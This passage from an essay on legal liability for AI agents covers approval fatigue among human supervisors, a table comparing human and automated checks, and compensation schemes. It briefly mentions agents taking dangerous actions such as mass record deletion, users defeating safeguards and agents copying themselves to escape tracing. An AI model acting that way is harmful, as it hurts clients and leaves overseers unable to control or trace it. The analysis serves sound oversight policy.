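2. If it cannot, the supervisor bears none of the loss. The supervisor's share goes to whoever made prevention impossible, such as a developer whose screen hid the command or a deployer that allowed too little time.
3. If it can, the court applies the ordinary test of due care, and a supervisor who deliberately ignored the danger bears more of the loss.

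Suppose an agent asks one employee for 200 approvals a day, and each takes three minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take ten hours. Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, or 50 in a year of 250 working days. The first two rows of the table use rates from Anthropic's tests, in which people caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests and an automated check blocked 89%. The third row assumes that the employee sees every dangerous request the automated check misses and catches half of them.

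| Arrangement | Checking time needed each day | Dangerous actions that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Employee approves all 200 requests | 10 hours | 47 or 48 |
| Automated check only | None | 5 or 6 |
| Automated check, and employee approves the 10 riskiest requests | 30 minutes | About 3 |

If each dangerous action costs a client $20,000, the first arrangement causes about $950,000 of harm a year and the third about $55,000. Under ordinary comparative fault, the developer can point to the employee's click after each loss, and the employee's fault counts against the employer. The developer therefore saves money by asking for approval of everything.

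If liability matched control, an employee's click to approve a request would count for little when the employee had no time to check it. The developer would be responsible if its agent could not separate risky requests from routine ones. The deployer would be responsible if it had switched off that feature or given one employee too much work. An employee who had only ten requests a day and approved "permanently delete 48,000 records" without reading it could fairly bear some of the fault.

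Supervisors might try to exploit this rule by avoiding training or not looking at the screen. Courts should therefore ask what a careful supervisor would have noticed, and should not excuse deliberate ignorance. Developers might fill the screen with details so they can say everything was visible. Records of how often supervisors catch planted errors would be better evidence of what they can notice than the screen itself.

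The rule would also require a lot of evidence, and victims should not have to wait while companies argue about who overloaded an employee. The rule would work best if the deployer or its insurer paid the victim first and the companies divided the loss afterwards, as Britain plans to do with self-driving cars. Insurance would have to be compulsory for deployers for this to protect victims of small firms.

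### Where the comparison with cars fails

Some users of AI agents want to cause harm, unlike distracted drivers, who rarely want a crash and may die in one. Asking these users to approve each action doesn't prevent the harm, because they will approve it. A control-based rule makes a user who orders an agent to break into a company's network fully responsible, because that user can see, understand and stop what the agent is doing. But the company may be unable to collect damages if the user is anonymous or has no money.

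The victim may then seek compensation from the developer, whose liability should depend on how well its safeguards resisted the user. The AI LEAD Act would hold both liable in some cases, the user for intentional misuse and the developer for a defect that foreseeable misuse exposed. That is reasonable if a simple trick defeated the safeguards, but a user who spent months getting around strong ones should bear most of the responsibility.

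Cars are also easier to trace because they have number plates and usually remain at the scene, whereas an agent can copy itself, work through other companies' software and disappear. A rule based on a supervisor's control cannot be applied if nobody can find the supervisor, and some agents have none. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to an identifiable person or company and allows others to check its authority before it acts. Banks and websites could refuse unregistered agents, which would stop many careless users from hiding, although criminals would still look for services that did not check.

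Car insurance offers one precedent for the remaining cases. In Britain, victims of hit-and-run drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through their customers' premiums. A similar fund for AI could pay people harmed by agents that nobody can trace. AI companies would have to pay into it, perhaps according to how much people use their systems. Careful companies would pay for harm caused by others, so the fund should be able to recover its money from those responsible if investigators later identify them.
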